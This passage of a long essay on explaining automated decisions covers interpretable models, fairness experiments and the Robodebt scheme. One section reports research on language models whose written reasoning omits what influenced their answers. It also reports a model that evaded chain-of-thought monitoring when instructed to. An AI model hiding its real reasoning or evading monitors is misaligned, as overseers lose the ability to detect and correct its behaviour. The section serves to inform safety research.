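An analyst can recover some of what is missing by measuring interactions between inputs. Here the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is the penalty for having both debts at once. With 30 inputs, though, there are 435 pairs to report, before counting any larger groups. Shapley values do work perfectly on scorecards, the models that least need explaining, because no line of a scorecard depends on any other. Compared with somebody who had the same file but no missed payment, the first lender's applicant would get −30 for the missed payment and zero for everything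 else.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, like the extra $800 a month in the loan letter. The applicant with both debts might learn that the lender would have approved her if she hadn't had a car loan. This is true, and more useful to her than two zeros. But the same is true of the credit card, which she might find easier to give up. If she hears about both options, clears both debts and applies again as (0,0), the lender will refuse her again.

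A counterfactual explanation describes one change that would have turned a refusal into an approval, but not the rest of the rule or the reason for it. In the relabelled network, an applicant with both features could accurately be told that she would have been approved on a Wednesday. She would then know what to do next time, but the explanation would probably lower her opinion of the bank.

Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the complicated one, then use the simple model as an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation can't be fully accurate, because if it were, the bank could use it instead of the original model. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether the explanation they got is wrong.

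Even if a simple model matched every output of a complex one, it might not explain how the complex one works, because the two can reach the same outputs from different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She disputes ProPublica's account of how COMPAS works, but doesn't settle whether the scores treat black defendants fairly.

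Explanations of image classifiers can be even less informative. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The Eurozine essay criticises a 2016 system that labelled a bird a Kentucky warbler "because" it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. According to the essay, one program identified the species and a second then chose a description to match. A reader could therefore mistake the description for an account of how the first program recognised the bird, and not realise that she had no explanation.

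### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that in high-stakes cases organisations should use models people can read instead of explaining black boxes. What counts as readable varies with the subject. For data in tables, it often means a short list of rules or a small number of factors, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

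Her best-known evidence again concerns COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, based mainly on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. An algorithm learned these rules from data, although they look simple enough that a probation officer could have written them.

The simpler model also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If the people filling in the COMPAS form get each item wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A judge who could read the model would also see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this.

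Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something, like the entries in a credit file. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by no more than 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the results, spotting mistakes in the data and correcting them.

The two imaginary lenders illustrate how this can happen. A scorecard with a line for each debt can't match the network, but one with the single line "exactly one existing debt" matches it perfectly. Somebody only has to notice that the decision depends on the number of debts. That takes a minute with two inputs, but with hundreds it might take a skilled team months or be impossible.

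According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, Rudin would ban black boxes from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the organisation using them could prove that no readable model is about as accurate. This rule would probably exclude black boxes from these decisions almost entirely, according to the survey. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share her low opinion of post-hoc explanations, calling them "fool's gold". But they think that choosing a readable model sometimes means accepting a less accurate one, in medicine for example, and that it is better to admit this.

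Both positions are reasonable, because how much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. Rudin's case is strongest for credit, bail and similar decisions based on tables of facts, which are also among the decisions people worry about most. It is much weaker for language, where nobody has a scorecard that can summarise a medical file. She also admits that companies have little reason to offer readable models, since it is hard to charge for one that fits on an index card. When a company sells a secret model where a readable one would do just as well, the opacity its customers face comes from secrecy, the oldest of Burrell's three sources.

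### Incomprehensible programs before machine learning

People were writing programs that nobody understood long before computers learned from data. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, the MIT computer scientist Weizenbaum (1972) described the huge systems that governments and armies had come to rely on, including one that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had built these systems over many years. By the time the systems came into use, most of the original programmers had left, and no single person or small team could understand how they worked. As a result, he argued, organisations were making decisions by rules that "no one knows explicitly", and nobody dared to change the rules much in case the whole system stopped working. He repeated the argument in a chapter on "incomprehensible programs" in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

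Human beings had written every line of these programs. Their size made them harder to understand, though a program needn't be enormous by today's standards to be incomprehensible. According to the Eurozine essay, Weizenbaum later said the same about Globus, a simulation of the world economy with some ten thousand lines of code, about a fifth as many as an average iPhone app had in 2013. The essay also quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that it was misleading to say that a program does only what its programmer told it to do. On large projects, he wrote, "There isn't any one programmer."

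Weizenbaum objected to the military systems but not to Mathlab, a complicated program that did advanced mathematics. If a user thought one of Mathlab's answers was wrong, and there was no bug, she was disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory that she could look up and dispute. The military systems were patchworks of techniques that happened to work, so there was no theory to dispute.

Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, adds that whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline's booking system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Zednik later argued much the same about machine learning.

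If opacity alone explained people's alarm, these older programs should have caused plenty of it. They did alarm Weizenbaum, but he also complained that officials had handed their decisions to machines and that nobody took responsibility for the results any longer. His worry combines opacity with the absence of a human, and nothing he wrote about the Pentagon's systems separates the two.

A programmer had a reason for writing each line of an older program, even if she later left without recording it. In machine learning, training instead gives each weight a value that, together with all the others, reduces the model's errors, so no programmer ever had a reason of that kind for a particular weight.

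### Reading a language model's reasoning

Large language models are the hardest to interpret of the systems that organisations now use to help with decisions about people. They are also the first of these systems that can write fluent reasons for whatever they produce. Researchers have tried to understand them by examining their internal calculations and by reading the reasoning they write.

Researchers have had some success in studying the inside of a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a stand-in made of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, then traced which features led to an answer. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas became active and helped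 produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

However, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of the calculation. Their stand-in is also an approximation, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies to it, though changing features in the original model is a good way to check it. By 2025 researchers could follow some of the steps behind some answers, but they couldn't list everything that had produced a given decision, such as a refusal based on a forty-page loan file.

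Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text is much easier to read than the calculation that produced the answer, but it may leave out or misdescribe that calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked afterwards how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Reasoning written before the answer can be unreliable too.

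Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured option C. Where the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures may be out of date.

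In a loan decision, the equivalent of the hint might be a branch manager's remark in the file. The model could write a page of sensible reasoning about the applicant's income and never mention the remark that changed the decision. The applicant would have reasons that were easy to follow and even intuitive, but they wouldn't be the real ones. Experiments on public attitudes could test whether such reasons would reassure her anyway.

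AI companies read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is doing something it shouldn't, and they call the model monitorable if a reader can detect this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A more detailed document that accompanied the release, quoted in The Stack, describes the drop in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

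OpenAI based these findings largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also judged Astra better behaved than Sol overall, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These are the company's claims about its own product. If they are right, a model can become safer to use even as it becomes harder to read, though monitoring has become a less dependable way to catch any misbehaviour. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking its models besides reading their reasoning.

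Some of its researchers had expected this. Gizmodo recalls that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. It is fragile partly because a model needn't reason in words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which the network passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until models did all their reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, though they didn't claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

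## Do people mind the missing explanation or the missing human?

The difficulty of explaining machine-learned models matters to the opacity hypothesis only if explanations would make people worry less. Surveys and interviews show what people think bothers them. Experiments can test whether they are right by changing the explanation or the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. The experimental results conflict, partly because researchers have meant very different things by "an explanation" and "a human".

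### What people say

Most people tell pollsters they want a human involved in automated decisions. In a representative survey, 73% of Germans did not want algorithms to make decisions without a human check. In a European survey, 64% of respondents said that algorithms might be objective, but that they felt uneasy about computers making decisions about them and preferred humans. The alternative answer was that algorithms are preferable because their decisions are more objective and the same for everyone.

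These answers seem to support the hypothesis that people mind the missing human, but neither question separates wanting a human from wanting an explanation. Someone may want a human to check a decision because she expects that person to be able to tell her what went wrong.

For *"A cold, technical decision-maker"* (2020), Allison Woodruff and colleagues got more detailed answers from five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants thought AI followed rigid criteria, which they saw as suited to mechanical tasks but not to subjective or morally complex judgements. Woodruff and colleagues introduced the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system.

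Being able to negotiate a decision is different from getting an explanation or dealing with a human. A benefits office could explain exactly which deadline a claimant missed and still refuse to consider that she was in hospital at the time. Talking to a human clerk wouldn't help her either if the clerk had no authority to extend the deadline.

People's own accounts of why AI decisions worry them are weak evidence of the cause. When a bank uses software to turn someone down without giving a reason, she gets neither an explanation nor a human decision-maker, so she can't tell from that experience which absence upset her. She may also feel uneasy first and think of reasons afterwards. And she can ask for an explanation in a survey without giving anything up, so her answer doesn't show how much she would give up to get one.

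### Paying for a human who can change the rule

In early 2020, researchers at a large university ran two laboratory studies in which choosing a human cost money. They recruited 90 students for each study and made about a third of them "deciders" and the rest "workers". Each worker had eight minutes to drag as many on-screen sliders as possible to their exact midpoint, and earned 10 cents for each one. The researchers paired the workers, doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair, and pooled each pair's money.

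The pair then had to share it, and people disagree about what would be fair. Suppose one worker places 20 sliders, the other places five, and the faster worker is the lucky one. An equal split of their €4.50 gives them €2.25 each. If each keeps what she earned and they divide the bonus equally, the faster worker gets €3 and the slower one €1.50. A winner-takes-all rule could give the faster worker everything.

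Before the work began, each decider voted for one of six rules for sharing the money, and a computer selected one of the votes at random. The workers knew about the vote, but not what the six rules were or which one had been selected. Each worker could then pay 10 cents to choose who would apply the selected rule, or pay nothing and state no preference.

In both studies, the choice was between a human and a computer that applied the winning rule automatically. In Study 1, the human could switch to another rule after seeing how the pair had done, and got €10 either way. In Study 2, the human got €10 for applying the winning rule and nothing for switching.

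| | Chose the human | Chose the computer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1: a human free to change the rule (60 workers)** | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| **Study 2: a human who would lose his pay by changing it (58 workers)** | 14% | 19% | 67% |

Three times as many workers chose the human as chose the computer when the human could change the rule freely, but that preference disappeared when changing it would cost the human his pay. The researchers concluded that people value a human's discretion, not a human's presence for its own sake, so they see a human who would lose his pay by departing from the rule as no better than a computer.

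This result counts against the simplest version of the human-absence hypothesis, in which any human would satisfy people. It also counts against the view that people object only to the opacity of machine learning, because the computer in this experiment learned nothing from data and applied a rule that a human had voted for.

But the computer was still opaque to the workers in one important way, because they didn't know the rule. They knew how the computer would behave, but couldn't have predicted a particular split or said why it would be fair. In terms of the grid of four loan refusals, the experiment compared a human and a machine only in the opaque row. A worker who doesn't know the rule has good reason to want someone who can abandon it if it turns out to be absurd. If she had known the rule was an equal split, she might have been happy to let the computer apply it.

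The researchers hid the rule because a worker who knew that it rewarded merit could have guessed how fast she would be and chosen whatever was likely to pay her more. But hiding it also meant that the experiment couldn't show how many workers would still have paid for discretion if they had understood the rule. The researchers accept that transparency could still matter for algorithms, and that a learned system might have put people off more.

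The workers may also have expected more from discretion than they got. Only four of the 20 deciders who could switch rules freely did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally voted for. They seem to have used their discretion to get the rule they preferred rather than to respond to a hard case. Workers who ended up with a human who was free to switch placed about 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the computer. The researchers suspect that slower workers were hoping for mercy, but the workers who actively chose the human were not significantly slower than those who actively chose the computer.

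Study 2 is small, and only 19 of its workers expressed any preference. Some of the others may have preferred a human, but not enough to pay 10 cents for one. The students also attended a technical university, and people less comfortable with technology might have paid for a human who could only apply the rule. Finally, no worker could choose a computer that could make exceptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether discretion has to be human.

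### Explaining a judge's decision

To tell whether people mind the missing explanation or the missing human, an experiment has to vary both. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two that do. In the first, 1,710 Americans read about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but the versions varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he got a hearing, and whether the process was interpretable.

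In the interpretable version, the decision-maker used a flowchart, so John or anyone else could work out how much each factor mattered and how a change would affect the result. In the other version, the process was too complex to describe in simple terms. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated it 0.47 points higher when a human decided. Interpretability raised ratings by 0.31 points and a hearing by 0.30. The gap between human and machine was somewhat wider for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, but that difference could be chance. This counts against the idea that people mind automation only when the stakes are high, although even the camera was worth a lot of money.

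In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, to test whether interpretability or a hearing helped either algorithms or judges more than the other. They found no sign of a difference. People saw an interpretable algorithm as fairer than an uninterpretable one, but the same was true of judges, so the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and judges stayed about the same.

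Holding a hearing also raised the algorithm's rating, even though John was speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision was rated about as highly as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", meaning that a court could make up for the missing human by giving people more in other ways. But this only works when the human judge offers less, and a judge who also held a hearing and explained her decision would still be rated higher.

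### Explaining a refused nursery place

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, got a very different result. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a child's place at a nursery, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some letters ended with an official's signature, while others had no signature and opened by stating that the decision was fully automated.

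They also varied the reasons. In the nursery case, a mother wanted a place for her three-year-old at a bilingual nursery within walking distance, and received a refusal in one of five versions:

- **No reason:** the refusal alone.
- **Empty reason:** a statement that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations.
- **General rule:** the criteria for allocating places, such as the capacity of the chosen nurseries, without applying them to her case.
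- **Causal reason:** the general rule, plus the fact that the nurseries she had chosen had no free places.
- **Counterfactual reason:** the general rule, plus the fact that she could have received an offer if she had considered nurseries further away.

Every kind of reason made the decision seem fairer, whether an official or the automated system made it. Reasons about the mother's own case had the largest effect, and they raised fairness ratings more for the automated system than for the official. Across the three scenarios, the gap between the two was more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when people got no reason, an empty reason or a general rule. It fell to 0.17 with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. The gap nearly vanished for the university application, but a smaller, clear gap remained for the nursery place.

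The next table uses these ratings for a rough version of the test that the grid was designed for. It shows how much fairer each alternative seemed than an unexplained machine decision, based on the regression estimates in the two articles. "Explained" means interpretable in the American bail experiment and giving a causal reason in the German letters.

| | American bail experiment | German letters |
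|---|---|---|
| **Machine, explained** | +0.26 points | +1.21 points |
| **Human, unexplained** | +0.54 points | +0.58 points |
| **Human, explained** | +0.88 points | +1.40 points |
| **Share of the total gained by explaining alone** | 30% | 87% |
| **Share of the total gained by a human alone** | 61% | 41% |

The opacity hypothesis predicts that explaining a machine's decision will achieve more than half of what an explanation and a human achieve together. This prediction fails for the American bail decisions but holds easily for the German letters. The human-absence hypothesis has the opposite results. Adding a human is worth almost the same in both experiments, just over half a point, but an explanation is worth nearly five times as much for the German letters as for the bail decisions.

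The most likely reason is that the German participants got better explanations. Henning and Langenbach gave them the actual reason for the refusal, in a sentence or two. Chen and colleagues told participants that John could find out how the decision worked, but didn't tell them what he would find. The uninterpretable version in their experiment was also less opaque than a letter with no reasons, because participants already knew that the decision depended on the risks of John fleeing or committing more crimes. The bail experiment therefore compared a fairly opaque decision with a somewhat clearer one, which makes it the weaker test of the opacity hypothesis.

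The German letters are a weak test of whether people mind the absence of a human. The only sign of a human in them was a signature, and participants read nothing about how the official had considered the case. The reasons given also left little room for judgment. An official can't do much about a full nursery, whereas a judge deciding on bail has to assess a person. Henning and Langenbach warn that their result might not hold for decisions that are contested or need discretion.

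In the German data, the effects of having an explanation and having a human decide also seem to overlap. If they were independent, an explained human decision should have gained about 1.79 points, the sum of the separate gains of 1.21 and 0.58, but it gained only 1.40. Part of what people missed when the official was absent may therefore have been a reason for the decision, which they perhaps assumed an official would have. In the American experiment, the combined gain was roughly the sum of the two separate gains.

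But not all of the benefit of giving reasons came from understanding. The empty reference to "applicable regulations" gave the mother no useful information, yet across the three scenarios such references raised the ratings of automated decisions by about 0.3 points, a quarter of the increase from causal reasons. For the university application, the empty reason did as well as the detailed ones when an official decided, but clearly worse when a machine did. People seem to have taken the official's word more readily, perhaps because they overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions.

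### The same explanation from a human and a machine

In the loan experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants got identical explanations from either a human or an automated system. Among the 196 people whose answers the researchers analysed, the automated system scored 3.68 out of 5 for informational fairness and the human scored 3.47. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

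Informational fairness, which is narrower than fairness in general, measures whether people think they received adequate information about the process and its outcome. The explanation ranked eleven facts by importance, from credit history at the top to gender at the bottom. Such a list might seem thorough from a machine but odd from a loan officer, so some people may have rated the human lower for explaining the decision as a machine would. Participants' comments led Schoeffer and colleagues to suspect another cause, that people expected the machine to be free of emotion and subjectivity.

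The participants were also young, with an average age of 26, and 42% were students. Those who knew more about AI preferred the automated system more strongly, while those who knew less showed no significant preference. The experiment is good evidence that a fairness gap isn't inevitable when people get detailed explanations. But every version included explanations, so it can't show that they removed a gap.

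Yurrita, Draws and colleagues ran a loan experiment that included a version without explanations. They found that explanations made the procedure seem fairer in the informational sense, and that a right to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. That result favours the opacity hypothesis over the automation hypothesis, but with 267 participants they could easily have missed an effect of a fifth of a point, which is about the size other experiments suggest for light oversight.

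### Do people just expect machines to make mistakes?

People may prefer human decision-makers because they believe humans are more accurate. To examine this, Chen and colleagues asked participants how often they thought the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to put his case.

They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained. If people rated a judge and an algorithm equally fair whenever they thought the two were equally accurate, beliefs about accuracy would explain the whole gap. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy explained about 29% of it, and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27%. The feeling that the decision-maker understood John explained 12%, and his chance to speak explained only 2%.

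If these estimates are right, people object less to a machine's lack of sympathy than to the quality of its work. The gap might then shrink once people see good evidence that a machine is accurate. But the method assumes that nothing else affects both a participant's belief and her fairness rating, and someone who dislikes robot judges on principle might rate them low on both accuracy and fairness. Chen and colleagues adjusted for one such influence, people's trust in legal authorities, but acknowledge that they can't verify the assumption.

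The 1,598 American participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022) thought a human and a machine would be about equally accurate at predicting crime, school graduation and refugees' chances of employment. They still rated fully automated decisions as less fair. Statistically adjusting for beliefs about accuracy hardly changed this.

The two results may be compatible, because the studies described their machines differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach made clear that no official could override the machine, which people could dislike even if they thought its predictions were excellent. Chen and colleagues described the algorithm's skill without drawing attention to the lack of an override, so doubts about its skill were more likely to affect the ratings.

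People may also want an explanation partly to check for mistakes. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 participants. People valued interpretable AI regardless of its accuracy or autonomy, and thought interpretability more important when stakes were high and resources scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, including when stakes were high and resources scarce.

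So people who say they want explanations may give them up for better decisions, at least when choosing a policy for others. A patient might reasonably accept a diagnosis that nobody can explain if it is right more often. This suggests that some people want explanations mainly as protection against error, which weakens the opacity hypothesis without supporting the automation hypothesis. It is also consistent with how little people worry about search engines.

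### How much of a human is enough?

The laboratory experiment with sliders compared a human with full discretion to one who could barely afford to use it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested the levels in between, using stories about where police should search, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. In one version, a human decided alone. In another, a computer assessed each case and the human always assessed it too. In a third, the human usually relied on the computer and sometimes looked into a case himself. In the last, the computer decided and nobody could override it.

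Participants didn't learn the outcome of any case, so they were rating only the procedure. Their average ratings, out of 7, were:

| | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee settlement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human alone** | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| **Computer advises, human always checks** | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| **Computer advises, human sometimes checks** | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
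| **Computer alone** | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People liked the combination of a computer and a careful human best, mainly because they expected it to be the most accurate. Across the three stories together, they rated a human who only sometimes checked the computer about as highly as a human who did all the work, but for school admissions they clearly preferred a board that considered every application. Full automation came last overall, though its average rating was still on the fair side of the scale, and for police searches people rated a human alone no higher than full automation.

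The official who rarely checked could still overrule the computer whenever he wanted, just as the free decider in Study 1 of the slider experiment could change the rule but usually didn't. The experiments suggest that people care a good deal about whether somebody has the power to say no, and less about how often that person looks at a case.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on courts in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the reviewer eliminated the fairness gap, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny.

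This strongly supports the human-absence hypothesis as an explanation of the gap, but it makes the remedy look worse. Chen and colleagues warned in 2026 of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight could make a flawed automated process seem legitimate. Suppose a county's bail model wrongly recommends jail for many people from one district. A judge who glances at each recommendation and signs it might restore the public's confidence without freeing any of them. More careful reviewers might catch such errors, but how carefully the reviewer looked had little effect on participants' ratings.

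The reviewer fully reassured white and conservative participants but only partly reassured Black liberals. This may be because a judge's final say is less comforting to people who expect judges to treat them unfairly, but confirming that would require measuring the expectation in the experiments. The 2022 study of police, schools and refugees is a reason for caution about simple explanations. Its Black participants rated the procedures as fairer than other participants did, largely because they thought the procedures, including the fully automated version, were more accurate.

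### When people prefer the machine

Algorithm aversion is common but far from universal. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it as people avoiding algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported that people disliked machines making moral decisions in law, medicine and war, and linked this to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. A clear explanation of the machine's reasons wouldn't address that objection.

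But people sometimes prefer machines, as several studies reviewed by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach show. In one, students rated an algorithm's university admissions decisions as fairer and less biased than a committee's. In another, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few Black people worked in the local police force. In a third, public employees thought a machine was fairer for simple tasks and a human was fairer for complex ones that were hard to quantify.

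These results make more sense if people compare the machine with the particular human they would otherwise expect to face. A police officer can use his discretion to overlook a minor offence, but he can also use it to be harsher to people he dislikes. A driver who fears being singled out therefore benefits from a camera that treats every car alike. A student with an unusual history, however, may want a committee that can consider it.

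The opacity hypothesis can't easily explain why people prefer red-light cameras to officers. People understand the rule the camera enforces, but officers enforce the same rule, so the camera's advantage is that it can't choose whom to stop. The human-absence hypothesis explains the preference even less well, because people liked the camera for removing the human. Among people who distrust those in charge, automation can reduce worry even when nobody explains how it works.

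### What each experiment can support

The next table lists what the researchers changed, what they kept the same, and what they found.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider experiment, 2020 | Whether the human could freely change the rule | A rule hidden from workers; a rule-bound computer as the alternative | Workers preferred a free human to the computer, but not one who would lose his pay by changing the rule |
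| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Human or algorithm, interpretability, hearing | John's case and his defeat | Interpretability and hearings helped both; the gap remained |
| Henning and Langenbach | Official or automated system, five kinds of reasons | The case and the authority's decision | Reasons about the individual case closed most of the gap |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Human or automated system | Detailed explanations and a loan refusal | The automated system did better on informational fairness |
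| Yurrita and colleagues | Explanations, human oversight, right to contest, stakes | A loan procedure | Explanations and contestability helped; no evidence that oversight did |
| Nussberger and colleagues | Interpretability, accuracy, stakes and other features | AI systems throughout | People valued interpretability but put accuracy first |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Four levels of human involvement | Few technical details and no known outcome | Occasional checks did about as well as a human alone; full automation came last |
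| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Human, algorithm, or human reviewing an algorithm | Court and arbitration decisions | A reviewer closed the gap, though only partly among Black liberals |

The German letters are the best evidence for the opacity hypothesis. They gave people real reasons in plain language, and those reasons alone had most of the effect that an explanation and a human could have together. The hypothesis is therefore plausible for routine decisions with clear criteria, including many refusals from public offices. It is much less plausible for bail, where people still want a judge even when they know how the decision is made.

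The human-absence hypothesis needs a small but important change to account for how much power the human has. People often rate a decision as fairer when a human takes part, but the slider experiment suggests that the human must also be able to depart from what the machine or the rule would do. People seem to value this power even if the human seldom uses it, so a bank could satisfy many customers with a reviewer who almost never changes a decision.

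All these gaps are also quite small. The fairness gap was usually around half a point on a seven-point scale, and many people rated fully automated decisions as fair. Participants were nearly always judging somebody else's refusal, in a story that took a few minutes to read. A person who has lost her own benefits might care much more about a missing reason or a missing human, and the two concerns might not increase equally.

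Only the slider experiment had real consequences for the people judging the procedure, and they were given no information about the rule. A better test would give people real money to lose, show half of them exactly how the rule works, and vary whether a human could make an exception. If those who knew the rule would not pay to have the human, the wish for discretion would turn out to be mostly fear of an unknown rule. If they still paid, a missing explanation could not be the reason.

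## Why have simple automated rules caused outrage too?

Unlike most of the experiments, public scandals show how people react when they lose money, a university place or their freedom because of automated decisions. Two of the biggest scandals didn't involve machine learning. The Australian government used simple arithmetic to claim debts from people on benefits, and England's exam regulator used a formula to set school leavers' grades. In two other cases, one American and one Dutch, people went to court partly because a system was secret, although both systems may have been fairly simple too.

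### Robodebt: how an average created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office had records of each person's annual earnings. To compare the two, the department used income averaging, which divides the annual figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

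A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her $26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that her benefit was $500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned. On an income of $1,000 a fortnight she would have been entitled to nothing, so the department would ask her to repay 13 × $500, or $6,500, even though she owes nothing.

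Averaging is accurate for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. It was also the wrong legal test. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the rules for calculating benefits required the department to consider what a person had actually earned in the fortnight.

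The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes what happened after the software found a mismatch. The department asked the recipient to prove that she had not under-reported her income, and demanded the money if she couldn't. Some of the supposed overpayments dated from 2010–11, so people had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The department could have required employers and banks to produce these documents, but it left the task to recipients, who had no such power.

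Until Robodebt, staff normally investigated a mismatch before the department claimed a debt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a public inquiry's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, and that it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

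### Who understood Robodebt, and when

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was flawed from the start. Income averaging broke social security law and often gave wrong results, and the demands for repayment caused real suffering. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

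Income averaging is easy to understand, since it only requires dividing by 26, but officials hid it from people who might have stopped it. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the advice from another department, Social Services, that using averages in this way was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated.

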